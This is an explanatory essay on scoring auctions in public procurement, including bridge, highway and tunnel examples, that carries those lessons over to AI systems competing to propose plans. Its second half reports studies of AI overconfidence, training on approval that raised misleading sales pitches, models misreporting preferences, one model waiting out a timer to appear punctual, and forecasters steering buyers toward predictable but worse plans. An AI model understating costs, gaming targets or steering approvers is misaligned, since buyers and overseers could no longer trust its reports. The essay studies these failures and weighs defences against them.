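Suppose any firm can build a basic bridge for 100. A more durable surface is worth another 30 to the buyer. Half of all firms can add it for 10 and the other half for 28, but the buyer can't tell which are which. Two firms bid, and each knows the other's costs. If only one can add the surface for 10, it offers just enough to win. When the buyer announces a scoring credit of 30 for the durable surface, the higher-cost firm can offer the durable bridge for 128, so the lower-cost firm can charge 128 too. When the announced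 credit is 20, the higher-cost firm does better to offer the basic bridge for 100, and the lower-cost firm can charge only 120.

The table shows the price the buyer pays, minus 30 if it gets the durable surface.

| Announced reward | Both firms have the cheap method (25%) | One firm has it (50%) | Neither has it (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 93.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
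| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a reward of 20, the buyer gives up the durable surface when neither firm can add it cheaply. This costs the buyer 2 in a quarter of cases and saves it 8 in half of cases. With a reward of 5, the buyer never gets the surface.

The buyer has to stick to the rule it announced. If firms expect it to order the surface later through a change order anyway, the lower reward loses its effect. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, point out that public buyers can commit fairly easily because the call for tenders legally binds them.

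Asker and Cantillon also proved that a scoring auction is better for the buyer than setting a minimum quality and choosing the lowest price. A minimum standard gives firms no reason to exceed it, even if they could do so cheaply, and the buyer has to set it without knowing their costs. In the bridge example, the buyer pays a net 93.5 on average if it requires the durable surface and 100 if it doesn't, compared with 90 if it scores the surface at 20.

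When firms submit sealed bids and the winner is paid what it asked, some buyers do better by letting each firm offer a menu of prices and qualities than by scoring bids. But Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that scoring does better than bargaining, because competition lowers the price by more than enough to make up for scoring's less flexible design.

These results assume that the winner delivers the quality it promised, so they don't show that scoring works when firms make promises they expect to break.

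### When the promise is a date

Suppose firm A bids 100 and promises to finish a road in 12 months, while firm B bids 105 and promises 10 months. The buyer values each month at 3, so it adds 3 to each bid for every month promised. A's total is 136 and B's is 135, so B wins. If B then takes 13 months and pays no penalty, its actual total is 105 + 39 = 144, which is 8 more than the total A offered.

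B gained 9 in the scoring by promising 10 months instead of 13. To remove that gain, the buyer has to charge B a penalty of 3 for each late month, the rate it used to score the bids. B then receives 96, and the buyer's true cost is 96 + (13 × 3) = 135, the total that won B the contract. If the penalty is only 1 a month, B pays 3 for a promise that was worth 9, and it would have gained even more by promising 8 months.

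American highway departments call this method A+B bidding, where A is the price and B is the promised time multiplied by a daily cost to road users. By 2003, 38 states used it for large projects where time was critical, according to Asker and Cantillon's 2008 paper.

Scoring bids on completion time as well as price seems to work well in California. Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared similar highway contracts that the state awarded with and without time scoring between 2003 and 2008. Contractors finished the scored contracts 30 to 40 percent faster, and commuters gained more than the state paid in higher costs. The comparison uses actual completion times, so optimistic promises can't explain the difference. Lewis and Bajari also estimate that using an efficient version of the method on every contract would have gained $1.14 billion, nearly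 22 percent of the contracts' total value. That figure is less certain because it comes from a model and includes contracts that the state had chosen not to score for time.

*Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011), a follow-up study of Minnesota, reports that inspectors found no more quality violations on the scored contracts than on the others, even though the work was rushed. Some contractors had paid for rush orders, hired big crews and worked around the clock.

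### Weak penalties in Minnesota

In the Minnesota contracts, the state set the deadline itself and charged a fixed penalty for each late day. Lewis and Bajari used project engineers' daily records from 466 contracts between 1996 and 2005, of which contractors finished 55 percent early, 11 percent exactly on the deadline and 34 percent late. The cluster at the deadline suggests that contractors worked just fast enough to avoid a penalty. Contracts with higher penalties relative to their length were also less likely to finish late, although the study had no natural experiment to show that the penalties were the cause.

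The penalties depended only on the size of the contract, not on how much traffic the work held up. On the 87 contracts for which Lewis and Bajari estimated traffic delays, the average penalty was $1,140 a day, about 8 percent of the estimated cost to commuters. In California, the incentive was worth roughly $14,000 a day, though on much larger contracts, according to *Incentives and Adaptation* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011), an earlier draft of the Minnesota study.

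Minnesota charged damages on only 24 percent of the late contracts. The project engineer could waive them through a change order once commuters could safely use the road, which is reasonable if the remaining work doesn't hold up traffic. In a scoring auction, however, routine waivers would favour the firm that promised the most unrealistic date.

Lewis and Bajari simulated the effects of stronger incentives on a typical $1.2 million contract. Compared with no penalties, the existing system gained about $26,000, counting commuters' time and contractors' extra costs. Charging every penalty would more than double the gain. If contractors instead paid 10 percent of the traffic cost for every day of work, starting with the first, the gain would be $267,000. This works better than a deadline because a contractor that is ahead of schedule still saves money by finishing sooner.

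The 10 percent charge would add little risk, since contractors' payments would typically vary by only about $12,000. Charging the full traffic cost would be riskier. In the earlier draft, the typical variation was $47,000, more than a third of a 10 percent profit on the average contract.

Drivers would get most of the gain, while the highway department would pay the higher bids. A department with a fixed budget may therefore have little interest in strict penalties, even if the public would be better off.

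### Formulas that depend on other bids

Many buyers award points for price and quality instead of putting a money value on quality. A common formula gives the lowest bid full points for price and gives every other bid that maximum multiplied by the lowest price divided by its own. With 60 points for price and 40 for quality, a very low bid that scores too poorly on quality to win may still change which of the other bids wins, because it narrows the gaps between their price scores.

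| Bidder | Price | Quality points | Total if only A and B bid | Total if C also bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 90 | 78 |
| B | 120 | 39 | 89 | 79 |
| C | 80 | 5 | – | 65 |

C's bid reduces A's lead over B on price from 10 points to 8, so B wins and the buyer pays 120 instead of 100. Neither A nor B has changed its offer. B could arrange for a friendly firm to submit C's bid. If the buyer rejects C's bid as abnormally low and recalculates the points, A wins again.

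The buyer can avoid this problem by scoring each offer on its own, with a formula such as V(q) − p. If each quality point is worth 1.5, A scores 45 − 100 = −55 and B scores 58.5 − 120 = −61.5. A wins whether or not C bids.

Evaluators usually award quality points based on written proposals, so a firm can raise its score by hiring a good writer. Between A and B alone, one more point for a better-written proposal would bring B level with A, the same effect as cutting B's price from 120 to about 118. The buyer can penalise a contractor for finishing late, but can't easily penalise it for gaining quality points through persuasive writing.

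Evaluators may also give all bidders similar marks. If every firm gets between 34 and 37 of the 40 quality points, price will decide most contests. The EU's proposed minimum weight for quality may therefore have less effect than it appears to.

Buyers can reduce these problems by scoring only promises they can check, such as which engineers will work on the job or how many years a road will last before it needs resurfacing. But a contractor has a reason to neglect whatever the buyer doesn't measure, and the buyer may not find out for 15 years that a contractor exaggerated how long a road would last.

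### Can a buyer score risk?

Suppose two firms each bid 100 for a tunnel. Both know there is a 30 percent chance of hitting water, which would add 20 to the cost, but only firm A says so in its bid. If the buyer adds the expected extra cost of 6 to A's price, firm B wins. If water then appears, B asks for a change order. The buyer would pay 106 on average with either firm, but A loses the contract because it disclosed the risk.

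Giving points for a thorough list of risks would still reward good writing, because firms can fill the list with problems they know how to handle and leave out the ones that would worry the buyer.

The buyer can do better by naming the risk in the tender and making every firm price it. It might define "water" as an inflow above a certain rate, ask each firm what extra it would charge if that happened, and add 30 percent of that amount to the firm's bid. B then has to commit to a figure. If it would charge 20, its total is 106, the same as A's. If it would charge nothing, its total stays at 100, but it has to deal with any water at its own expense.

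As in a unit-price auction, a firm can skew its bid if it knows water is more likely than the buyer thinks. The method also covers only risks the buyer has thought of.

A buyer could instead ask each firm for a range, such as a finish between 10 and 14 months with 80 percent confidence. The buyer must penalize firms both for missing the range and for stating a wide one. Otherwise a firm could say "between 1 and 100 months" and always be right.

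When the buyer scores time, a later date already makes a bid less attractive. A suitable late penalty can therefore turn the promised date into a statement of confidence. Promising one more month means that the firm has to cut its price by the scoring rate to keep the same total. In return, it avoids one month's penalty if it would otherwise have finished late. The firm does best when

**chance of finishing late = scoring rate ÷ late penalty**

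Suppose a job is equally likely to take a firm 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 months. The buyer scores each month at 3, and the firm needs a total of 136 to win. The table shows how much the firm receives on average after penalties.

| Penalty per late month | Promises 8 months | Promises 10 months | Promises 13 months | Promises 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 104 | 96.8 | 94 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 94 |
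| 12 | 64 | 82 | 94.6 | 94 |

A penalty equal to the scoring rate protects the buyer's money, but the firm loses nothing by promising an impossible 8 months, so the buyer can't use that date to plan the road's opening. With a penalty of 12, the firm does best by promising 13 months, which it has an 80 percent chance of meeting.

This honesty is expensive because a firm that is running late will spend up to 12 to save a month that is worth only 3 to the buyer. *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts, and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2014) notes that higher penalties also increase the contractor's risk. Cautious firms will therefore raise their bids. Even with higher penalties, a firm with nothing to lose can still promise 8 months.

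Cost ranges are harder to check than dates. The buyer normally doesn't see what the work cost the contractor under a fixed price. It does under a cost-plus contract, but a contractor that has predicted a cost of up to 130 has little reason to stop at 110.

The buyer could also record how often each firm meets its promised dates and compare that with the firm's stated confidence, without charging a penalty. But it would need many finished contracts to learn much. A firm that promised ten dates with 80 percent confidence, and judged its chances correctly, would still miss at least four about 12 percent of the time if the delays were unrelated, so four misses would not prove that a firm was overconfident.

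## Do AI systems understate the cost and risk of their own plans?

A buyer can also ask several AI systems to compete for a job. Each proposes a plan with its expected cost, duration and risks, and a human or another AI system chooses one. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, described this arrangement in *The Open Agency Model* as an alternative to a single powerful AI that plans and acts on its own. In his version, some models generate varied proposals, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. He had large jobs in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

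An AI system that proposes a plan succeeds when somebody picks it. If other systems then do the work, the proposer is more like a railway promoter than a contractor, because it never has to deliver at its own estimate. Drexler expects evaluators to reject poorly explained plans, but a clearly explained plan can still cost twice its estimate.

An AI system that proposes a plan might understate the cost because it misjudges how the work will go. Its developers may also have trained it on human approval, or kept it because its plans were often chosen, and either could favour low estimates without any intent to mislead. Or the system may state a lower cost than it expects, and only this last case is low-balling. No published study appears to have measured whether AI systems low-ball when they compete for a human's approval. The available experiments each test part of the question, mostly on programming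 tasks, because a computer can check whether the work succeeded.

### Forecasts of success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 100 programming tasks. A typical solution changed about 107 lines of code across four files. Before each attempt, a copy of the model estimated the chance of success. It could read the existing code but not run it. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked for similar forecasts on 93 easier tasks.

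| Model | Easier tasks: average forecast | Easier tasks: succeeded | Harder tasks: average forecast | Harder tasks: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on the harder tasks) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |

The models' forecasts hardly changed with the difficulty of the work. Claude's success rate was 54 points lower on the harder tasks, but its average forecast was only 13 points lower, and the other two models' average forecasts were higher. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and tools. Still, forecasts that respond so little to difficulty may explain why Kaddour and colleagues found overconfidence in every model, while Fradkin and Krishnan found that the GPT models were too cautious.

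On the harder tasks, a person who always picked the most confident model would usually have picked Gemini, which succeeded least often. Comparing the forecasts wouldn't have helped much, because the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87 percent of cases, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that every model it tested was overconfident on a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Most models could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Overconfidence was lower in more capable Claude models but showed no trend with capability in the GPT or Llama families. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

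The newest models in these three studies are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Later models may predict their own success more accurately, but they may also seem less overconfident only because they succeed more often. For example, a model that always predicts a 70 percent chance of success is overconfident when it succeeds 35 percent of the time and too cautious when it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

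### Forecasts of cost and time

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. All six models in the MarketBench study underestimated how many tokens they would use. GPT-5.2-pro came closest, forecasting about 2,600 tokens and using 4,000. Claude Opus 4.5 forecast about 15,000 and used 36,000, while Gemini 3 Pro forecast 1,800 and used 56,000.

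Part of this error may come from how Fradkin and Krishnan asked for the forecasts. They gave the models a description of the task, but the actual figures came from runs in which the models could test and revise their code many times. A forecast based on writing a single answer would include fewer tokens.

That excuse is weaker in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026), where eight models explored the code with their usual tools before forecasting their token use. Every model still forecast too few tokens, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. The models were worst at forecasting how much they would read. At each step, a model rereads the whole record of its earlier steps, so the total can run into millions of tokens. Some error is unavoidable, because the most expensive of four runs at the same task typically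 used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

By contrast, models tend to overestimate how long their own work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models from four families overestimated by a factor of four to seven. They often predicted minutes, as a person might, for work that took them seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and also found that most forecasts of running time were too high.

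A system trying to make its plan look attractive would have reason to understate both tokens and time. The errors go in opposite directions, which suggests that models have little information about how they work, but the buyer still pays several times the forecast.

A model can also finish on time without a good forecast. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of that time in 63 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for Fable 5.1. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, the model appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait.

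Giving models their own records helps with some of these errors. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model its success rate on other tasks and told it how far off its forecasts had been. The average forecast of success rose from 73 to 81 percent, close to the actual rate of 79 percent. But the typical token forecast rose only from 19 to 25 percent of actual use, even though the records included how much each model usually underestimated.

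### Confident models win auctions

Competition can favour low stated costs even if every forecast is honest, as the winner's curse does among builders. Fradkin and Krishnan turned the models' forecasts into bids for a simulated auction. The bidder receives its payment only if it succeeds and loses $2 if it fails, so its break-even bid is

**(token cost + $2 × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success**

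Token costs were small enough to ignore here. Gemini forecast an average 93 percent chance of solving a task and would bid about $0.15 at that forecast. GPT-5.2 forecast an average of 63 percent and would bid about $1.17. Each model solved 80.6 percent of the tasks, for which the right bid is about $0.48. To win, a bid had to be below a random limit between zero and $1. Gemini won 85 percent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5 percent.

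Gemini also made the largest profit, because the tasks were easy enough for it. The tasks in the other study were harder, and Gemini succeeded 22 percent of the time. The same confidence there would have lost it at least $1.34 per task. If a buyer keeps the models that win most often and drops the rest, stated costs will fall even though no model has changed its forecasts.

Fradkin and Krishnan then had six models bid for 50 real tasks. The models solved 29 in the first run and 23 in the second. Fradkin and Krishnan blame most of the drop on Gemini, which bid aggressively and won work that other models would have done better. When the models were given their own records before bidding, they solved 28. That could easily be chance, since two runs of the same set-up had already differed by six.

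In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated an online marketplace in which eight models set their own prices when bidding for small jobs, and a formula chose the winners on price and reputation. GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, with winning bids that averaged 55 percent of the client's budget and a win rate of 93 percent. When the researchers revealed the previous round's winning prices, bids kept falling, and the models spent less time training to improve their work.

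This shows that models will undercut each other, but not that they misstate anything. The client pays the bid price, with no change orders, so a lower bid does save it money.

### Training on approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics. A larger model played 20 customers, who chose between pairs of pitches, and El and Zou trained the small models on the pitches most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the customers' reasons. Another model then checked whether the pitches misrepresented the products.

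| Model and training | Gain in contests won against the untrained model (percentage points) | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

Misrepresentation increased in all four cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But the increases were about half a percentage point or less, and they were largest for Qwen, whose sales hardly improved, so these results are weak evidence that misleading pitches persuaded customers. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

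Their other experiments also had mixed results. Training on the reactions of simulated social media users raised the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation from 1.7 percent to as much as 4.8 percent, while Llama's share fell from 7.8 percent to as little as 5.5 percent.

Like these customers, a person approving a plan cannot check the claims before choosing. Training an AI system on approval might therefore lower its stated costs in the same way. El and Zou did not test this, because none of their tasks required a model to state a cost, a schedule or a risk. Their models were also much smaller than any a company would use to plan a factory. A more capable model might be better at judging which understatements an approver will miss, but its developers may also have trained it more thoroughly to be honest.

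### What a model states and what it expects

Showing that a model deliberately understates cost or risk requires a measure of what it expects that is separate from what it states. Barkan and colleagues used the model's decisions as that measure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. For each contract, they asked the model to estimate its chance of success and to accept or decline.

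GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit. Across the models, stated confidence strongly predicted whether they accepted a contract, which Barkan and colleagues take as evidence that models report their confidence reliably.

A risk-neutral bidder should accept any of these contracts when its chance of success is above 50 percent. After several failures, Sonnet 3.5 turned down many more contracts, but its stated confidence fell much less. Barkan and colleagues conclude that it was risk-averse. It could also have been acting on a lower estimate than the one it stated, and the decisions alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The models also had nothing to gain from exaggerating, because nobody was using their stated confidence to choose between them.

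Models misreport information in some settings where doing so benefits them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines rules that match participants by their stated preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, once common in school admissions, applicants can do better by listing a safe school first instead of their favourite. Models misreported their preferences extensively under rules of this kind. Misreporting a preference is different from understating a cost to a human, but this finding makes it harder to assume that a model will be honest when the rules reward dishonesty.

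The company that offers the AI proposer may also be the one understating costs and risks. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) argues that an AI agent's provider knows its true ability but the customer doesn't. A model may be poor at estimating how often it fails, but its provider can record the failures and could still instruct it to quote a low figure.

Researchers rarely see contractors' internal cost estimates, but they can test whether competition lowers an AI model's estimates. They can ask one copy of the model for an estimate with nothing at stake, and ask another copy, with the same information, to compete for a human's approval. If the first copy estimates a cost of 130 and the second states 100, and the difference persists over many trials, it comes from the competition. *Diagon* (2026) describes a simulated market in which models submit sealed bids for each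 other's tasks, and the model that posted the task picks the winner. Researchers could adapt this market for the test by adding an estimate with nothing at stake and letting a human choose the winner.

Even a consistent gap wouldn't prove that the competing copy still expected a cost of 130, because the prospect of winning might have changed its estimate. Barkan and colleagues cite work that infers a model's confidence from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. One commenter on Drexler's post argued that, for this reason, people should not only read a plan but also examine the activations behind it for signs of deception.

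## Which procurement remedies carry over to AI proposers

A buyer can protect itself against an AI system's low estimate without knowing whether the system was mistaken or misleading. Most remedies for low bids also don't require proof of intent, but governments developed them for firms, which own property, want future contracts and must answer to courts.

An AI system that proposes a plan owns nothing it could forfeit. Its developer can copy, retrain or replace it. A buyer can ask it for several plans and can often try it on similar tasks before choosing. Once work has started, though, the buyer faces lock-in, as in ordinary procurement. A company whose database is half rebuilt can't easily switch to a rival plan.

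An AI system usually comes from a company, which has money and a reputation to lose. A penalty can therefore act on the company through its profits or on the AI system through its training.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares training an AI system to writing a contract. Developers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behavior. Like a construction contract, the rule has gaps because its designers can't foresee every situation or measure everything they care about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle a group of targets without finishing the race.

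The comparison suggests that rewarding an AI proposer for human approval is risky. A proposer rewarded whenever someone picks its plan is like a contractor paid for winning the bid, regardless of the project's final cost.

Law and custom help fill the gaps in human contracts. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker carries boxes across a room under a contract that doesn't mention the vase in the way. The worker walks around it anyway, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that penalties imposed from outside "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They propose research on training systems to predict what a community would condemn and to count that condemnation as a loss, but they report no experiments.

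The same gap affects time estimates. A builder who promises a bridge in 12 months means a bridge that meets ordinary standards. When an AI proposer estimates 4 hours for a program, the estimate may cover only a version that passes the available tests, without documentation or handling of unusual cases.

### Fixed prices become budgets

A fixed price deters a low bid if the bidder has to pay for the overrun and can't expect a rescue. An AI system can't pay for an overrun, but its provider could if it sold finished jobs at a fixed price. Bai and colleagues think token use varies too much for purely upfront pricing, and they expect providers to keep charging by consumption. That puts customers on something like cost-plus terms. A provider may even gain from a low estimate, because a customer who approves a job that looks cheap still pays for every token it uses.

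The nearest replacement is a hard budget, which stops the system after a set number of hours or amount of computing. Suppose a company approves a plan estimated to take 4 hours and sets a limit of 6, but the job takes 10. When the system reaches the limit, it needs another 4 hours to finish. Starting again with a rival's honest plan would take 9, so the company does better by extending the budget, and if it always does so, the limit won't deter underestimates.

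Lock-in may be weaker with software than with bridges. If a rival system could finish the uncompleted work in 5 hours, enforcing the limit would add 1 hour instead of 5. This depends on how well AI systems can continue each other's work, which a company could test before relying on it.

A strict limit can also cut off work worth paying for. Fradkin and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 a limit of 15 minutes on each of 50 programming tasks, and it solved 24. With twice the time and different software around it, it solved 35, but used about 74 times as many tokens. They suggest that bidders state their chance of success at several budgets, so the buyer can decide how much to spend before work starts. They haven't tested this, and a system could overstate its chances at every budget.

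A budget also encourages skimping on whatever the buyer doesn't measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research showing that strong rewards for measurable work can draw effort away from the rest. A programming system short of time might skip its security checks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI agents should hand work to each other, raises the same concern about agents that compete on price and speed. It recommends that some checks be compulsory whatever the budget.

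### Bonds and penalties

Like a firm with no assets, an AI proposer has nothing to lose by underbidding. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit money before it starts and forfeit the deposit if the buyer successfully disputes the work. An agent that defaults might also have to cover the extra cost of hiring a replacement. This closely resembles a performance bond, but they haven't tested the design.

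The provider would most likely supply the deposit, which would give it a reason to retrain or withdraw a system that keeps underestimating. This works if the buyer and the provider are separate businesses. If a company runs its own AI proposers, losing a deposit only moves money between its accounts.

Fradkin and Krishnan's live auction included a penalty, in internal credits, that rose with the model's stated confidence. The penalty was 40 percent higher at a stated 90 percent chance of success than at 50 percent. Gemini still bid aggressively. The credits had no value outside the experiment, so this is weak evidence about penalties with real consequences.

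Developers can penalise an AI system more heavily than a buyer can penalise a firm, because bankruptcy limits what the buyer can collect. In training, they can lower the system's score whenever a job exceeds its estimate. But if they penalise only overruns, the system may learn to state 20 hours for every 10-hour job.

### Correcting claims with past results

A builder's record can deter low bids if the builder wants more work. An AI system may have no stake in its next job, although its provider does. The record is still useful as information, because computers can log hours and tokens for every job. Evaluations of contractors, by contrast, have to be written by officials and defended in disputes.

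Suppose three AI proposers offer to convert a company's accounts to a new format. The company knows how long each proposer's earlier jobs took and how long the proposer had said they would take.

| Plan | Claimed hours | Past ratio of actual to claimed time | Corrected hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 1.0 | 9 |

Plan A looked fastest but is probably the slowest. The company can choose between B and C on other grounds. This correction can change the ranking because each proposer gets its own ratio, whereas a uniform uplift would have left the ranking the same. This matters because forecasts can rank proposers wrongly. Of the six models Fradkin and Krishnan tested, Gemini forecast the lowest token use and used the most.

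*Agora* (2026) tests a similar correction, applied to confidence instead of time. In its auction, AI agents bid for tasks, and each bid is supposed to reflect the agent's chance of success. With uncorrected bids, the auction was less accurate than a strong baseline on four of five benchmarks. Correcting the bids raised its accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, enough to beat the baseline on all five. The result supports correcting bids, though the tasks had checkable answers and did not require agents to forecast hours or costs.

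Corrected forecasts can still be badly wrong on a particular job. Multiplying all of a model's forecasts by the same number doesn't change their correlation with actual use, which Bai and colleagues found to be modest at best. If Plan A's past ratios ranged from 1 to 6, the job could take anywhere from 4 to 24 hours.

The company also learns how a plan turns out only if it chooses that plan. If it has usually picked the lowest claim, it will have plenty of data on A's proposer and very little on C's, whose ratio of 1.0 might come from two jobs. A's proposer won mostly when its claims were unusually low, so its ratio of 2.5 may exaggerate its error on a typical job. The company could carry out some rejected plans to collect data, which is practical for a small computing task but not for a factory.

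A new version of a model has no record, and its predecessor's may no longer apply. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. The researchers trained a small model on the past answers of eight language models to predict which answers would be right. Its predictions carried over well to models it hadn't seen, but less well to new sets of questions. Adjusting it with 5 percent of the new data made up most of the difference. The tests used exam questions, trivia and database queries, so they don't show that a model's record on programming tasks would help predict the cost of its construction plans.

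Providers can also manipulate their records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reputation depends on persistent identity, because an agent can otherwise return under a new identity, as a contractor can by opening a new company. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy tasks.

A provider that knows how the buyer corrects claims can lower its claims to compensate. If A's proposer claims 3.2 hours instead of 4, the corrected figure is 8 and the proposer wins, but the job still takes 10 hours. If A's ratio is an average over ten earlier jobs, this result raises it only from 2.5 to 2.56. The provider could win ten such jobs before the corrected claim reached 9. Giving recent jobs more weight would raise the ratio faster, but would also let one unlucky job distort it.

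### Milestones and trial runs

Milestone payments protect a buyer that can tell whether the firm has passed each test and is willing to stop the project if it hasn't. An AI system has no staff to pay, so the buyer can release computing time and permissions at each stage instead of money.

Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until every piece has a precise check, and naming a backup agent in advance to take over if the first one misses a deadline. A computer can check many stages of programming work in seconds. Keeping a second AI system available should also be much cheaper than keeping a second supplier of astronaut capsules, for which NASA had to pay billions of dollars.

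The company in the example could also start all three plans at once, which with builders would mean paying three firms to start the same bridge. If each plan has four equal stages, the first stages will use about 7 hours of computing in total but finish within 2.5 hours. The company will then see, before committing to any plan, that A's first stage took 2.5 hours instead of 1. It will lose nearly 5 hours of computing on the two plans it drops.

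Trial runs are less useful if the difficult work comes last, and a proposer that designs its own stages may arrange them that way. Some first steps also cannot be undone, such as deleting old accounts.

### Questioning low claims

When a buyer questions a low bid, it relies on an honest firm being able to prove its advantage, such as a quarry next to the building site. AI proposers can produce plausible explanations whether or not their estimates are right. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its internal state. The company should therefore test the explanations it gets. If the explanation from A's proposer is that existing software will do half the conversion, the company can run that software on a sample of its accounts.

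Automatically rejecting claims far below the average would be easy to manipulate. One provider could enter many copies of its system under different names and move the average, as groups of builders did in Turin.

Asking for more estimates also costs money. In Bai and colleagues' tests, most models used less than half as many tokens to forecast a job as to do it. GPT-5.2 used under 6 percent as many, so ten of its forecasts would cost less than 60 percent as much as the job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about 32 percent as many, so ten would cost more than three times as much as the job. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on one forecast as on the job.

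### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Buyers can get a firm to be more honest about the date it promises by charging the right penalty for lateness, provided the firm can pay. Developers can reward an AI system's accuracy directly in training, over thousands of practice jobs, for example with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives a forecaster the best average score for stating what it expects.

Getting truthful forecasts is harder when they affect which plan the buyer chooses, because the buyer can score only the forecasts for the plan that goes ahead. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule then no longer produces truthful forecasts.

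*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier research in which one plan has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 25 percent. An AI system forecasts both, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. If the system is honest, the buyer picks the better plan and the system scores −0.69 on average. If it puts the better plan's chance at 20 percent, the buyer picks the worse plan and the system averages −0.56, a better score because that plan's outcome is easier to predict. A system trained only for accuracy could therefore learn to steer buyers away from good plans.

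Hudson proposes having two systems forecast every plan and scoring each system on how much more accurate it is than the other. Choosing a more predictable plan then helps both equally, so neither gains from steering the buyer. Hudson proves that if both systems know the true probabilities, the buyer chooses the best plan. In a toy experiment, training with this method improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that the systems had already learned.

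The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. An AI proposer trained on human approval may also have something to gain from being chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) identifies this gap in earlier work, which assumed that experts had no direct interest in the decision. A simpler precaution is to have some systems write the plans and others forecast the results.

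### A second opinion from a similar model

A buyer can cheaply get an independent estimate from a second AI system with no stake in the choice, and may lose little by ignoring the proposer's own forecast. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another company, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2 percent of the time.

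But a forecaster with no interest in the result can still make the same mistake as the proposer. If both systems leave out the time someone needs to check the converted accounts, their agreement on 4 hours is very weak evidence for that estimate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they shared the error. The effect was especially strong when the judge and the model came from the same provider.

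Adding more judges helps less than it seems. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine, equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

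Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers, so choosing a model from another company isn't enough. They recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples. These studies tested how models judge answers, not how they forecast costs, but a buyer could run the same check on jobs whose actual cost it already knows.

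### Approvers who want a yes

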